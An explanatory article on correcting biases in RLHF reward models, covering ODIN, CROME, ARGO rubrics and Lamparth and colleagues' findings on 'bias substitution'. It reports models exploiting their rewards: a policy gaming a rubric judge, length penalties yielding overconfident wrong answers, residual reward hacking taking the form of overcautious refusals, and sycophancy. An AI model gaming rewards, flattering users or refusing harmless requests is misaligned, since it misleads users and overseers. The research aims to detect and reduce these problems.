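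The method failed on sycophancy because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with a user's wrong answer without also reducing agreement with right answers or causing other problems. They conclude that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with signals that the reward model needs. They also expect that a single projection won't remove the preference for text that sounds like a particular language model, because it is entangled with content. They didn't test the method on the preference for words like "freedom" or "love", or on the low scores for the names of social groups.

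### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Other methods build the correction into training. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two heads. Training pushes one head's score to follow length and the other's to be unrelated to it. Developers then discard the length head. In the original experiments, this produced better chatbots at the same answer length. When Bu and colleagues tested it on different data, a judge preferred the ODIN chatbot in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 31%. A feature such as length can be useful for one request and a distraction for another, and they did better by keeping the length head and letting the prompt determine how much it counts. That version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%.

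Causal reward models are designed to separate the features that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers, usually by training on artificial pairs of answers. CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a given question, then creates pairs that train the reward model to respond only to those qualities. Chatbots trained with it won 59.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on a standard test, against 52.4% with an uncorrected reward model. In a separate best-of-N test, it increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, from 19.0% to 37.2%, using artificial pairs that target length, but they tested only one small language model.

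Preference comparisons alone can't separate an answer's length from the information that comes with it, so every method described as "causal" has to add an assumption. One assumes that an answer written for a different prompt should always lose, and CROME relies on a language model's list of what matters. If the assumption is wrong, the reward model learns the mistake.

REFORM, a method presented in 2026, relies less on human guesses because it trains a reward model on failure cases that the model generates itself. This can expose errors that nobody anticipated. However, each case still has to be confirmed as a failure, and fixing these failures doesn't show which errors a chatbot will exploit next.

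### Replacing the score with written criteria

A rubric seems a more direct solution, because a person can read it and delete a bad rule. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI developed ARGO, which writes a rubric to match an existing reward model. A language model proposes rubrics, and a judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that bring the judge's choices closest to the reward model's predicted preferences.

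ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model gave credit for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. According to the rubric, that model also seemed to favour a confident tone and to accept the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model put more weight on accuracy and penalised invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from their preferences.

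ARGO also showed that a reward model for web pages ranked one page above another for its layout, even though some of the buttons on the higher-ranked page didn't work. A developer could add a separate test of whether the page works.

So far, ARGO explains reward models and doesn't replace them. Its rubrics for the ordinary users' model correctly predicted about 76% of the model's choices, and an unwanted preference could lie behind some of those they missed. Sodhi and colleagues say they don't know how reliably deleting a rule from a rubric would produce a better chatbot. They suggest training with edited rubrics and checking whether the behaviour changes without new faults appearing.

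Language-model judges have these biases too. They tend to favour long answers, and in tests of formatting and flattery, some judges had stronger preferences than reward models or people. Rubrics can also add a length bias. In a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. A longer answer has more chances to meet such criteria, and the trained model's answers grew longer.

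That model also learned to exploit its judge. Of the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Judges without a rubric rated the final model as more complete than the original, but less accurate, less relevant and worse overall. This was a single training run with a weak judge, and a stronger judge might do better, but it shows that a readable rule can still be easy to exploit.

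### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues, who include the two lead researchers behind the projection method, raise an objection that applies to all these remedies. After one bias is removed from a reward, training still favors high-scoring responses, so the chatbot may exploit any other flaws in the reward model more, an effect the researchers call bias substitution.

The test used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens to discourage long answers. Four models were trained with each of three values of λ, using different random seeds.

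| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated on the trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But on open questions, where the model had to write its own answer, accuracy fell by 15 points at the highest penalty while stated confidence rose by 4, widening the gap between them from 24 points to 43. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it.

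Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Expressions of doubt take up words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the pressure to be brief and the reward model's scores both push a language model to drop them. The runs without a penalty showed no such damage, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused it. The evidence for the explanation of how it did so is weaker. Most of the growing gap comes from falling accuracy, and the researchers didn't check whether the higher scores for confident answers caused the change, or whether the model declined to answer more often. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

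Other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to confidence. Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar length penalty with three other language models and a different reward model, and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals. A preference for short replies could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the chatbot and the post. This correlation doesn't show that favouring short replies would lead to more endorsement.

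### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The correction's effect depends partly on the language model the developer trains next, and the fixed set contains no information about that model's tendencies.

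A simplified version of the proof uses one feature that should affect the score, accuracy, and two that should not, length and confidence. The reward model adds up all three, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. The test shows that length no longer affects the score and that nothing else has changed.

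Now suppose that developers use the corrected reward to train four language models, with β = 1. In this simple setting, one point of reward for a feature raises that feature's average by 1. It also shifts the average of any related feature by the correlation between them. Removing the reward for length reverses those shifts. If the correlations are 0.5 or −0.5 wherever a relationship exists, the results compared with the uncorrected reward are:

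| In the language model's own answers, longer ones are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate and equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | The bias is gone |
| less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but with more unwarranted confidence |
| more accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| more accurate and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

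In the third row, average length falls from 1 to 0, as the developer wanted, but confidence rises from 0.5 to 1 and accuracy falls from 1.5 to 1. The test set gives identical results in all four cases, because neither its answers nor their scores depend on which language model comes next. Adding more answers, or a special section on confidence, wouldn't help as long as the set stays fixed.

Measuring the trained models' own answers distinguishes the four results almost by definition, because the results are defined by changes in confidence and accuracy, which can be measured directly from the answers. The formal definition counts any change in another unwanted feature as redirection, even a decrease, so a developer should check the direction of the change as well as the label.

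If the test answers come from the same language model that the developer will train, the tester can estimate the averages without training anything by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), as in the exponential solution for RLHF. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would favour answers that the original model rarely gives, which is also when reward hacking is most likely.

Despite the proof, fixed tests can help to rule out poor reward models, though they can't confirm that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and at 0.61 with results under PPO.

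One published method for removing length bias reduced it across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt. The method, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve to the relationship between score and length across all prompts, then subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length on general requests fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A fixed test that compared answers within each prompt would have detected the remaining length bias, but not a shift in bias to some other feature.

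### What a convincing test would cost

None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey provides the evidence needed to show that a bias was removed rather than relocated. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the survey team's own tests. Twelve others reported better answers after the correction but didn't measure enough of the other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers of the trained or selected models. This doesn't mean that the methods failed, and the 12 positive results are useful evidence. Most of these researchers were trying to reduce a particular bias, and this standard of evidence didn't exist yet.

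Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two language models from different families. Developers should report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, since the scale affects training. If quality falls, they should try weaker corrections. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the full correction went too far.

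Small models require a manageable amount of computing, and the researchers ran their own experiments on single GPUs or through online services. But comparing results with and without the correction on two language models, with four seeds each, takes 16 training runs. Best-of-N sampling avoids the training, but even with 64 answers per prompt, its KL divergence from the original model is only about 3.2 nats, so it may miss flaws that a model would learn to exploit with longer training. With either approach, the results may not hold for a much larger chatbot.

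Choosing what to measure is harder. The check can rule out substitution only among the features on the developer's list, though automated searches for biases could lengthen that list. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which open-ended answers lack. Developers can use questions with known answers instead, but the choice of questions matters. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who tested only multiple-choice accuracy would have seen shorter answers and no loss of quality.
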